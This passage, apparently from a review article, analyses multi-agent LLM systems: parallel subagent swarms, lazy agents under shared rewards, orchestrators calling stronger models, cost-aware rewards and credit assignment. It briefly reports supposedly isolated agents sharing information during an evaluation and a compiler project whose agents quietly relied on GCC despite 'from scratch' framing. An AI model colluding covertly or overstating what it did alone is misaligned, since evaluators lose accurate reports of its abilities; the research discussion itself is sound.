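K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten models, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain but only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator divides the work. Subagents that wait for each other or repeat the same search add to the rate without saving much time.

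K2.5 also came ninth in average accuracy, with 32.8%, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5%. This shows that a model can readily create subagents without being especially good at using them. It doesn't show that PARL failed, because K2.5 was working in an unfamiliar setup with other companies' models as subagents.

A high parallelism gain can overstate the time saved. The numerator is the time the swarm's own calls would have taken in sequence, which may be much longer than a single agent would have needed. In the earlier example, if every step takes a minute, the larger swarm does 502 minutes of work in 27 minutes, for a gain of 18.6. A single agent would have finished in 60 minutes, so the user gets the result only 2.2 times as fast.

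Gao and colleagues measure cost more completely, adding up the price of every call by the orchestrator and its subagents. More expensive runs usually got better results in mathematics and file downloading. On most of the other tasks, some cheaper runs did nearly as well as the best.

### When one agent leaves the work to another

K2.5's subagents are frozen, so they can't learn to do less work. But when developers train several agents together, one can stop contributing, as *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in ReMA, an earlier system for solving mathematics problems.

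ReMA alternates between a meta-thinking agent, which plans the solution and checks progress, and a reasoning agent, which is supposed to do the calculations. Both use the same model with different instructions. They share one reward, which depends on the final answer, and training gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

One problem asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself but overlooked the second E, and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank, then repeated 2,520 as the final answer. It could have caught the mistake by counting the letters.

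Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent's turn affected the next one by blocking the model from attending to the words of that turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. As ReMA's training went on, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

The researchers compared four configurations on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

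| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Both agents before training | 75.0 |
| After ReMA training | 74.4 |
| After ReMA training, with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6 |
| The fourth configuration, apparently the researchers' corrected method | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 amounts to only three problems, so the scores alone don't show that laziness did any harm. The change in influence is better evidence that one agent had stopped contributing. But influence isn't the same as usefulness, since the meta-thinking agent's miscount had a large influence on the answer to the "ELLIPSE" problem.

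Part of the cause seems to be a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides each turn's effect on training by the number of turns in the attempt, which is meant to stop long attempts from dominating. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares a short and a long attempt that begin in the same way and earn the same reward. Let T_S and T_L be their numbers of turns, and let κ be the size of a turn's effect in the long attempt, before the division, relative to the short one. Then

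effect in the short attempt / effect in the long attempt = (T_L / T_S) / κ.

The short attempt has the larger effect whenever κ is less than T_L/T_S. If two attempts succeed, one in 2 turns and the other in 6, and κ is 1, training reinforces a turn in the short attempt three times as strongly as a turn in the long one. Attempts with a lazy agent were consistently shorter early in training, so they had this advantage when they succeeded.

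If both attempts fail, the same formula makes training push harder against the short one, so the theorem doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' further claim that the division reduces the penalty for short failed attempts. The bias favours laziness only when lazy attempts succeed often enough, which is probably most common on problems that the meta-thinking agent can solve alone.

In this case, one trained partner leaves the work to the other, and both get the same credit because they share a reward. This differs from an orchestrator that creates too many subagents. In ReMA, dividing by the number of turns unintentionally had an effect similar to a small penalty for each turn when an attempt succeeded.

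The researchers' corrected method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and rewards turns that influence later ones. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The single agent had ordinary GRPO training.

| Model size | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
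| 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA, which uses two agents, did worse than one agent at every model size until the researchers changed the training. The division was only part of the problem. Putting it back into Dr. MAMR lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one set of difficult problems from 52.3 to 47.9, and removing the reward for influence instead lowered it to 45.3. These comparisons don't hold the number of tokens equal, so they don't establish that two agents use tokens more efficiently than one.

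### Which advantages survive at equal cost?

The three main arguments for subagents are that they can work at the same time, keep separate contexts, and specialise. To find out whether any of this improves results, evaluators have to compare a swarm with a single agent that has the same total budget. Otherwise the swarm may do better only because it does more work.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent arrangements on questions that require several linked facts. The five included debates, specialised roles and a sequence in which each agent passes its work to the next. The single agent and each multi-agent arrangement had the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

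Their theoretical argument is that passing messages can lose information but can't create it. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. A result called the data processing inequality says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, an agent that reads the whole bug report can see that annual customers are affected. If it sends another agent a summary that leaves this out, the second agent can't recover it from the summary. An ideal reasoner with the full report would do at least as well as one with only the summary.

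The experiments mostly agreed. With 500 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for the sequence of agents. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. With only 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%.

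The budgets weren't always equal in practice. On one set of questions with a nominal budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in a debate. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's controls didn't hold it to its budget, and that several calls produced more visible reasoning than one. The comparison also leaves out the tokens in prompts and final answers. Counting them would probably favour the single agent, since a group has to read the question several times.

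The theory assumes that a single agent can make full use of everything it sees, but real models often overlook details in long contexts. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that several agents may then do better, because each can filter or check a smaller amount of material. The theory also assumes that the messages contain nothing the single agent has not already seen. If twenty subagents each open a different web page, their replies include information that an agent working alone would have to find for itself.

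SwarmBench supports this exception. Gao and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 both as the orchestrator of a swarm and as a single agent, and let the single agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as the swarm. On writing long texts, the extra budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also kept its advantage on understanding long documents and searching the web. It scored lower on finding the cause of software failures, with 2.0 against the 3.2 that the single agent scored even without the extra budget.

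Although spending was equal, the swarm could choose among six models, while the single agent always used Claude Haiku 4.5. One of those six, GPT-5-mini, scored 33.4 on long texts by itself, higher than Haiku did with the larger budget. Some of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from choosing a better model for each part, and a single agent could get some of that advantage by using a better model.

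Another comparison helps separate the effect of specialisation from that of running in parallel. Gao and colleagues compared the parallel swarm with AOrchestra, which creates subagents but runs them one after another. Both systems used GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator. On web search, AOrchestra scored 38.6 and the swarm scored 38.7. On understanding long documents, the swarm led by 48.8 to 36.0. The runs didn't have equal budgets, but the web-search result suggests that subagents can be useful even when they don't run in parallel.

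The number of agents also matters. In the physics project, swarms of five did at least as well per token as agents working separately. After using as many tokens as the two separate agents combined, they scored 12.1 on the project's measure of success for one problem, compared with 1.0 for the separate agents, and 3.4 compared with 3.2 for another. The swarms of 18 and 48 did worse than their separate agents at equal token use. On one problem, the 48-agent swarm scored 1.4 and the separate agents 2.4. The larger swarms eventually found better results, and found them sooner, but only by using several times as many tokens.

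Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *MAS-Orchestra* from controlled tests. They vary features such as the number of independent subtasks, the length of the reasoning chain and the number of subtasks that contain misleading information. The benefit of using several agents depends on these features, on how evaluators check the answers and on the models' ability. Using several agents often helps little with difficult competition mathematics, perhaps because each step depends on the one before. Ke and colleagues therefore let the user limit the orchestrator to at most one subagent. Their training reward alone doesn't impose this limit, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

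At equal budgets, several agents thus keep little of their accuracy advantage over one agent on questions that fit comfortably in one context. They keep more of it on long documents and broad searches, though the mixture of models leaves some doubt about why. The K2.5 swarm's higher scores haven't been tested at equal budgets. A fair test would give a single K2.5 agent the swarm's total token budget and a way to continue when its context fills up.

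A swarm that takes more work to reach the same result can still be worth using if it is faster. Suppose each step costs 2 cents and takes a minute. The single agent in the earlier example costs $1.20 and takes 60 minutes, while the larger swarm costs $10.04 and takes 27 minutes. The user pays $8.84 to save 33 minutes, or about $16 an hour. That is a good bargain for a company whose billing system is down, but a waste of money if the job runs overnight and nobody needs the result until morning. A score based only on critical steps would rank the swarm higher in both cases.

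## What happens when an agent relies on stronger models or outside services?

K2.5's subagents are earlier versions of the same model, but an agent can also call a model much stronger than itself. A small model that sends its hardest problems to a large one can score highly without being able to solve those problems. Even if the evaluator counts the large model's fees, the score can overstate what the small model can do.

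### A small model in charge of larger ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Orchestrator-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to direct other models. It can use tools such as web search, a code interpreter, and several language models, including GPT-5.

The researchers tested it on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects; FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. They trained it from Qwen3-8B, so the table shows that model's results before and after training. Costs are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

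| Model in charge | Help available | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |

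Access to other models raised Qwen3-8B's HLE score by 25.9 points before any training, and training added another 6.5. About four-fifths of the improvement came from access to the other models. Training had a larger effect on cost, which it cut by two-thirds.

On τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-5 did when it handled every step. That lead is uncertain because OpenAI had reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce. The 40% also doesn't measure how much GPT-5 contributed to the result. If GPT-5 works out why a customer's phone has no signal and cheaper models look up the account and write the replies, the task may succeed only because of GPT-5, even if it took few of the steps.

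Orchestrator-8B's scores depend on which models it can call. When the researchers replaced all of its helpers with other models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, its score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 on HLE and to 48.8 on τ²-Bench, but only to 73.8 on FRAMES. It still beat every other model they put in charge of the new helpers, so it had learned something general about directing models. Even so, 37.1 is its score with a particular set of helpers, and an 8-billion-parameter model without them would score far lower.

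The model directing the helper matters too. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed that model while keeping the helper the same. The tests used GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web research and work with files and other tools.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B directing Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 |
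| Qwen3-8B, after training, directing Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash directing Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |

With the same helper, the score varied by 23 points depending on which model directed it. Some of this difference may come from extra attempts, since the trained Qwen3-8B made 56% more than the untrained one. A strong model can also direct others badly. In the first table, when GPT-5 could call other models, it mostly handed work to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and its HLE score fell by 14 points.

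### How training can put a price on each call

Untrained models often call the strongest helper regardless of its price. In a preliminary test, Su and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to get the best results at the lowest cost, and it still handed the task to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. They therefore included cost in Orchestrator-8B's training reward.

The reward for each attempt depends on whether it succeeded, what it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. Each quantity is rescaled from 0 to 1 within a group of attempts at the same task, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the fastest gets 1 for delay. The reward for a successful attempt is the sum of these values, each weighted by how much the user cares about it, and a failed attempt gets a reward of 0.

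Rescaling scores each attempt's cost relative to the other attempts. If three attempts cost 5, 10 and 25 cents, their cost scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. Attempts costing $5, $10 and $25 would get the same scores. The model therefore learns to prefer cheaper attempts, but not how much a saving is worth.

Rewarding an agent for using the tools a user prefers can also encourage wasteful calls. An employee with confidential files might prefer a search tool that runs on the company's own computers. The reward then increases with the number of calls to that tool, so a pointless extra search can raise it unless the weights on cost and delay are large enough.

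Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, use a simpler reward for a 7-billion-parameter model that can answer a question itself or pass it to one of a dozen or so others:

reward = success × (K − λC),

where success is 1 or 0, K is the value of a correct answer, C is the total cost of the calls, and λ sets how heavily cost counts.

On Olympiad Bench, a set of mathematics problems, one version of xRouter got 83% right at 0.32 cents per question. GPT-5 in the same role got 84% right, mostly by answering directly, but cost 2.87 cents per question. When untrained Qwen models in that role handed off questions, they sent more than 75% of them to GPT-5, while xRouter used a wider mix of models.

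Both rewards ignore the cost of failed attempts, so they understate the cost of expensive help on hard tasks. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and the router has a 5% chance of answering correctly by itself at no cost, or a 12% chance with a call that costs 0.5. Under xRouter's formula, the call earns 0.12 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.06 on average and working alone earns 0.05, so the router should make the call. But the formula deducts the call's cost only when the answer is correct, which happens 12% of the time. If the evaluator deducted it on every attempt, the call would earn 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.38 on average.

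Raising the penalty on spending in an agent's reward also doesn't reliably reduce what it spends. When Qian and colleagues raised this penalty, λ, from 1 to 2, the cost per Olympiad Bench question fell from 0.46 to 0.32 cents, but at 3 it rose to 0.41. They suggest that a very strong penalty hurts accuracy, and that training then changes spending unpredictably to recover it. Evaluators should therefore measure what a trained agent spends, even if its reward penalized spending.

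### What happened when researchers removed the price

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the price, because training also taught the models when help was useful. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Its orchestrator, E³-Orch, chooses an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks and assigns each one to a weaker helper or to a stronger one whose tokens cost twice as much.

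During training, the researchers return to a decision, let the orchestrator choose again and run the rest of the task from there. The cost reward compares each choice with the alternatives at the same point:

cost reward = (average cost of the alternatives − cost of this choice) / standard deviation,

where the average includes the choice itself. Unlike the other two rewards, this one also charges for failed attempts.

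Liu and colleagues report the share of calls to each helper on three benchmarks, and it changed differently on each. ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks, such as heating an apple.

| Benchmark | Weaker helper, start of training | Weaker helper, end | Stronger helper, start | Stronger helper, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59% | 75% | 41% | 25% |
| GAIA | 62% | 77% | 38% | 23% |
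| ALFWorld | 55% | 32% | 45% | 68% |

The orchestrator thus didn't simply learn to use the cheaper helper. On ALFWorld, it learned to pay for the stronger one more often.

Liu and colleagues then trained a version without the cost reward. The token counts below are in thousands per task, with the stronger helper's tokens counted twice.

| Tasks | Score with cost reward | Score without | Tokens with cost reward | Tokens without |
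|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3 | 50.6 | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Household tasks and shopping | 66.5 | 65.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Research | 14.2 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 12.9 |

When help was free, the orchestrator used 24% to 82% more helper tokens, and its scores fell slightly. In the translation experiment, a model also used free help even where it brought no benefit.

However, the prices were partly artificial. In the configuration that Liu and colleagues list, both helpers are the same Qwen model, and the "stronger" one differs only in that it can read twice as much text at once. The experiment shows that an orchestrator can learn to respond to prices that researchers assign, but not how much money it would save with real services.

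E³-Orch's GAIA score depends heavily on its helpers. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced them with GPT-5-mini, and the score rose from 20.5 to 45.7 with no further training of the orchestrator.

### What a price can miss

E³-Orch's cost measure includes only the text its helpers write. It leaves out the orchestrator's own tokens, the text the helpers read and the tools they call. One of these tools answers questions about images using a model with 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as either helper has. An orchestrator that passed more work to this tool could therefore appear more efficient.

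Services that do charge can have misleading prices. When Su and colleagues switched from one provider's prices to another's, Orchestrator-8B's reported cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents per task, while its scores stayed almost the same. Discounts can have a larger effect. If a provider attracts customers by charging 5 cents for a call that uses 50 cents' worth of computing, an agent that responds to the price will make the call for a benefit worth 6 cents.

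Stored answers also cost money to produce, though they can look free. Qian and colleagues sensibly suggest saving models' answers in advance so that a router can train without paying for live calls. If an answer cost $2 to produce and 100 attempts use it, each attempt should be charged 2 cents. If the stored answer solves the same task being evaluated, the result isn't a fair test of the agent's ability, whatever the charge.

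Fees per call don't include the cost of setting up and running the system. Qian and colleagues mention training the router, monitoring several providers and tracing faults between them, and conclude that a single capable model may be better for many applications. On Olympiad Bench, their router saved about 2.55 cents per question compared with GPT-5. If it cost $10,000 to build, it would have to answer about 390,000 questions to recover that cost.

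Finally, a service's fee doesn't include the harm done by its mistakes. Suppose the billing agent sends 10,000 invoices to a tax service that charges 1 cent each and gets one in 500 wrong. The service costs $100 and introduces 20 errors. If an employee paid $30 an hour takes 15 minutes to correct each one, the corrections cost another $150. The error rate can also change while the price stays the same, for example when the provider updates its software. Liu and colleagues assume that the descriptions of their helpers' abilities and costs are accurate and stable, but acknowledge that this may not be true in practice.

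### A new compiler that used an old one

Existing software is especially hard to price because it may have taken years to write but cost almost nothing to run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes an Anthropic project that relied on such software. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, wrote a compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a processor. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in model fees, the compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

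The project used GCC, a free compiler that people had developed over decades, in three ways.

The first was to find bugs. All 16 agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because they kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault involved one of the files the new compiler had compiled. Different agents could then work on different files.

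GCC also did part of the finished compiler's job. On x86 processors, which many PCs use, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit within 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler called GCC for this step. It didn't need GCC to compile Linux for the other two types of processor, ARM and RISC-V.

The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program. The agents had started writing their own, but these still had bugs.

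Carlini disclosed all of this in the same article. The use of GCC to find bugs is in the account of how the agents worked in parallel, and the other two uses come first in a list of limitations. Carlini also writes that Claude "simply cheats" on the 16-bit code. But Carlini opens the article by describing the task as writing a compiler "from scratch", and later calls the result a "clean-room implementation" that depends only on the standard library of Rust, the language the agents used. Someone who read only the opening could easily think that the new compiler built Linux for x86 without help.

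GCC is free, so adding its price to the $20,000 would change nothing. Asking what the agents could have done without GCC would be more useful. The x86 version of Linux wouldn't have started, though the ARM and RISC-V versions didn't need GCC to compile. The agents might not have got that far if they hadn't used GCC to help find bugs, but nobody repeated the project without it.

The $20,000 also excludes Carlini's own time. Most of Carlini's effort went into the agents' working environment, including the tests and a system that stopped new changes from breaking code that already worked.

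Carlini intended the 16 agents to share their work, but agents can also help each other without permission. A joint August 2026 investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated agents shared information during an evaluation (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An individual agent's score could therefore include other agents' work.

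### People use tools and experts too

Su and colleagues point out that people routinely rely on experts and software that can do things they can't. It would be odd to mark down a model for calling GPT-5 when we wouldn't mark down an accountant for using a spreadsheet. Knowing whom to ask is a valuable skill, and a customer who only wants correct answers has good reason to prefer Orchestrator-8B at 9.2 cents to GPT-5 at 30.2 cents.

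This is a good argument for letting agents use help, but it doesn't settle how to describe the result. A client whose lawyer wins a tax case with an accountant's help may well hire both again, but the client also pays the accountant's bill and wouldn't conclude that the lawyer could have done the calculations alone. It also matters whether the accountant will be available next time. A company that chose Orchestrator-8B for its τ²-Bench score of 80.2 but couldn't give it access to the same models might get a score closer to 48.8.

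### When to charge for help and when to disclose it

An evaluator should count each use of a dependency as an expense if it takes money, computing or somebody's time. To compare agents fairly, the evaluator should value those resources at what they cost without temporary discounts. A company choosing an agent for itself can reasonably use the prices it will pay. In either case, the total should include the cost of correcting a service's mistakes.

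An evaluation only needs to disclose a dependency that costs almost nothing to use, even if readers might otherwise credit the agent with the dependency's work. When a paid helper supplies the ability being tested, the evaluation must both count the cost and disclose the help, since readers can't tell from a 9.2-cent charge that GPT-5 answered the hardest part of a question.

A dependency is part of the ordinary environment if every agent in the comparison has it, users will have it too, and it doesn't do the work the evaluation is meant to test. The same software can therefore be part of the environment in one task but not in another.

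| Dependency | Task | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, called by a smaller model | Answering research questions | Charge and disclose |
| GCC, used for the 16-bit code | Writing a C compiler | Disclose |
| GCC, used to compile the repaired program | Fixing billing software written in C | Ordinary environment |
| Rust's standard library | Writing a C compiler in Rust | Ordinary environment |
| A stored answer to a smaller question | Writing a research report | Charge a share of the original cost and disclose |
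| A stored solution to the whole task | Any test of ability | Exclude the result |

Disclosure of an agent's helper models works best next to its score. A leaderboard could list "Orchestrator-8B with GPT-5 and other models: 37.1" and put its score with the replacement helpers, 22.0, on the next line. A customer without access to GPT-5 could then see which score was closer to what they would get.

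## How can credit and blame be divided among everyone who took part?

Listing an agent's helpers beside its score shows who took part, but not how much each contributed. Working that out, which is called credit assignment, is hard because an episode shows only what happened when all of them were involved.

Suppose the billing agent (A) can create a subagent (S) and ask the employee, its user (U), for help. An evaluator runs the repair many times with each combination of participants and gets these success rates:

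| Participants | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.2 |
| A and S | 0.5 |
| A and U | 0.6 |
| A, S and U | 0.8 |
| Any group without A | 0 |

An ordinary evaluation would run only the full team and report that the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

### Four ways to assign credit

Shared credit gives every participant the team's whole result, which is 0.8 here. It needs no extra runs, but the subagent would get 0.8 even if it had done nothing.

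Difference rewards, usually traced to a 2001 paper by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, compare the team's result with the result without one participant. If v is the success rate of a group and N is the full team, participant i gets

Dᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

The subagent gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, the user gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the agent gets 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. These add up to 1.3, although the team achieved only 0.8. The total is too high because the subagent and the user can't achieve anything without the agent, so the gains they bring are credited both to them and to the agent.

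Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to avoid this double counting in 1953. Imagine that the participants join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in the success rate when it joins. The Shapley value is a participant's average credit over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | S adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, S, U | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A, U, S | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
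| S, A, U | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| S, U, A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| U, A, S | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| U, S, A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.517 | 0.117 | 0.167 |

As a formula, the Shapley value of participant i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)],

where n is the number of participants and the sum covers every group C that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C join before i.

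The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up to the team's result, apart from rounding. Two participants who always add the same amount get equal credit, and one who never adds anything gets zero. The Shapley value is the only rule with these three properties that also lets evaluators add up credits across separate tasks.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a training method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, gives credit to an action instead of a participant. A separate model called a critic predicts the team's result, Q, for each action that one agent could have taken while the others' actions stay the same. The credit for action a is

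Q(a) − Σ π(a′) Q(a′),

where π(a′) is the probability that the agent would choose action a′. The second term, the counterfactual baseline, is the result to expect from the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose the subagent searches the code properly 90% of the time and returns an empty reply 10% of the time. The team succeeds 80% of the time after a proper search and 60% of the time after an empty reply, so its average success rate, the baseline, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. A proper search receives a credit of 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, and an empty reply receives 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18.

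### What the different answers are good for

Difference rewards are the right measure for deciding whether to keep one helper. Suppose using the subagent costs 0.15 of the value of a success. Removing it would save 0.15 and lose 0.2, so the company should keep it. If the company went by its Shapley value of 0.117 instead, it would wrongly drop the subagent, because 0.117 is less than the cost. But difference rewards can't be added together to judge the removal of several helpers. Removing both the subagent and the user lowers the success rate by 0.6, while their difference rewards add up to 0.5.

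Difference rewards also suit training because a subagent can't affect how well the team would do without it, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the team's result.

The Shapley value is more useful than difference rewards for dividing a fixed amount. If the three participants earned $480 for the repair and split it in proportion to their Shapley values, the agent would get $310, the subagent $70 and the user $100. Their difference rewards would add up to more than the total credit available.

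COMA's credit shows which actions an agent should take more often, but it is a poor measure of the value of having that agent on the team. If the subagent always searched properly, each search would receive zero credit, even though removing the subagent would lower the success rate by 0.2.

None of these numbers measures effort. The user gets 0.3 or 0.167 whether they answered one question in a minute or spent an afternoon checking invoices, as long as the success rates are the same. A subagent that reads fifty files and finds nothing useful gets zero. Evaluators therefore need a separate record of the resources used, such as the first of Liu and Li's two ledgers.

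The division of credit also depends on what would happen without the agent. The success rate of 0 assumes that the employee would leave the software broken. If the employee could repair it alone half the time, and the subagent were no help without the agent, the agent's difference reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 and its Shapley value from 0.517 to 0.267. For a company deciding whether to use an agent at all, the comparison with what the employee could do alone is more informative.

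### C3 replays an episode with different messages

COMA needs a list of possible actions, but nobody can list every message a language model might write. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, a method that samples a few alternative messages and checks what happens after each one.

C3 returns to a point in a recorded episode where an agent was about to write a message. The agent writes several alternatives from the same history, and the rest of the team then finishes the task one or more times after each. If every alternative gets the same number of runs, the credit for a message is

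average result after this message − average result after the other messages.

For example, the billing agent might write four different instructions to its subagent. After each one, the team tries to complete the rest of the task four times, and it succeeds 4, 2, 2 and 0 times. The first instruction's credit is its success rate minus the average rate of the other three, which is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. The last gets about −0.67, and the other two get zero.

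Chen and colleagues tested C3 on mathematics problems with a team of two agents, one to plan the solution and one to write it. They used C3 to rank alternative plans from four runs of each, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 new runs. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two separate rankings based on 16 runs correlated at only 0.73, so C3 came close to the best agreement possible. The correlation for a critic trained on the same data was 0.29.

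C3's estimates are correct on average, but they can be too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues checked this by splitting the runs after each alternative into two halves and comparing how each half ranked the alternatives. For the first message in an episode, the correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with a chain of five and 0.01 with a chain of ten. The first message in the chain of ten made so little difference to the final result that four runs couldn't show which alternative was better.

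They also used C3 to train the two-agent team. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% after training with a shared score and 69.3% after training with a critic. The advantage was smaller when answers could be longer. Averaged over four benchmarks, the team trained with C3 scored 2.3 points higher than the original model and 1.2 points higher than the team trained with a critic. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method because it regenerates only the messages that come after the change.

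### SHARP removes one subagent at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training a planner and the subagents it calls. They all share a reward when the final answer is correct, and each gets a small reward for valid tool calls. Each subagent also gets a marginal credit, which is the team's result minus the result the team gets with that subagent's work hidden. Since an answer is either right or wrong, this credit is 1, 0 or −1 in each episode.

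SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but the method only removes one subagent at a time from the full team, so its credit is a difference reward. In the billing example, the subagent would get 0.2 on average, not 0.117.

The planner's credit is the average of its subagents' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, multiplied by a constant. Ignoring the constant, if a useful subagent has a credit of 1 and a useless one has 0, a planner with one of each gets 0.5, and a planner with one useful subagent and nine useless ones gets 0.1. This gives the planner a reason to avoid creating useless subagents, although a harmful subagent reduces its credit no more than a useless one.

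In tests on four sets of research questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6 when trained with SHARP and 30.8 when trained with MATPO, which gives every agent the shared reward. SHARP's lead was largest on MuSiQue, at 50.8 to 47.0, but that test had only 200 questions, so the difference is seven or eight correct answers. The two methods scored almost the same on FRAMES.

Calculating a credit for every subagent nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained system then used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which could make up for the longer training if enough people used it.

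After training, 13.0% of subagents were useful by this measure and 4.4% were harmful. Hiding the work of any one of the other 83% or so made no difference. A developer couldn't necessarily remove all of them, because when two subagents find the same fact, it is lost only if the work of both is hidden.

The measure also depends on a reliable answer key. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A subagent reported that Virginia had no formal parties at the time, and the planner repeated this in its answer. With the report hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The subagent lost credit even though its report led to a more accurate answer. *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents this as an example of a harmful subagent, presumably because the key names that party.

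### A proposal to treat success and failure differently

Yang and colleagues propose a framework, still untested, that uses Shapley values only for successful episodes. When a team fails, there is no credit to divide, so the Shapley values would add up to zero. For failed episodes, the framework instead looks for the first message that put the task off track.

One method estimates each agent's Shapley value for a successful episode by replaying the episode without some of the agents. The replay follows the original messages until a missing agent's first turn, then the remaining agents write new ones. A team of 20 has more than a million possible groups, so Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders in which agents could join. Sampling 50 orders for a team of that size takes about 1,000 replays.

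The framework then divides an agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels each message 1 if it furthers the agent's contribution, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against it. If the agent's credit is φ and it wrote k messages, each message gets

φ × [1/k + λ(label − average label)],

where λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose the subagent has a credit of 0.12 and its three messages have labels of 1, 0 and −1. With λ at 0.3, they get 0.076, 0.040 and 0.004, which still add up to 0.12.

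When an episode fails, a judge reads the beginning of the transcript and decides whether the task is still on track. It repeats this with longer or shorter opening sections, halving the range where the error could be each time, so 64 messages need only about six checks. Training then teaches the agent to prefer a corrected message to the faulty one. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn credit, whereas some older methods treat everything after the first error as wrong.

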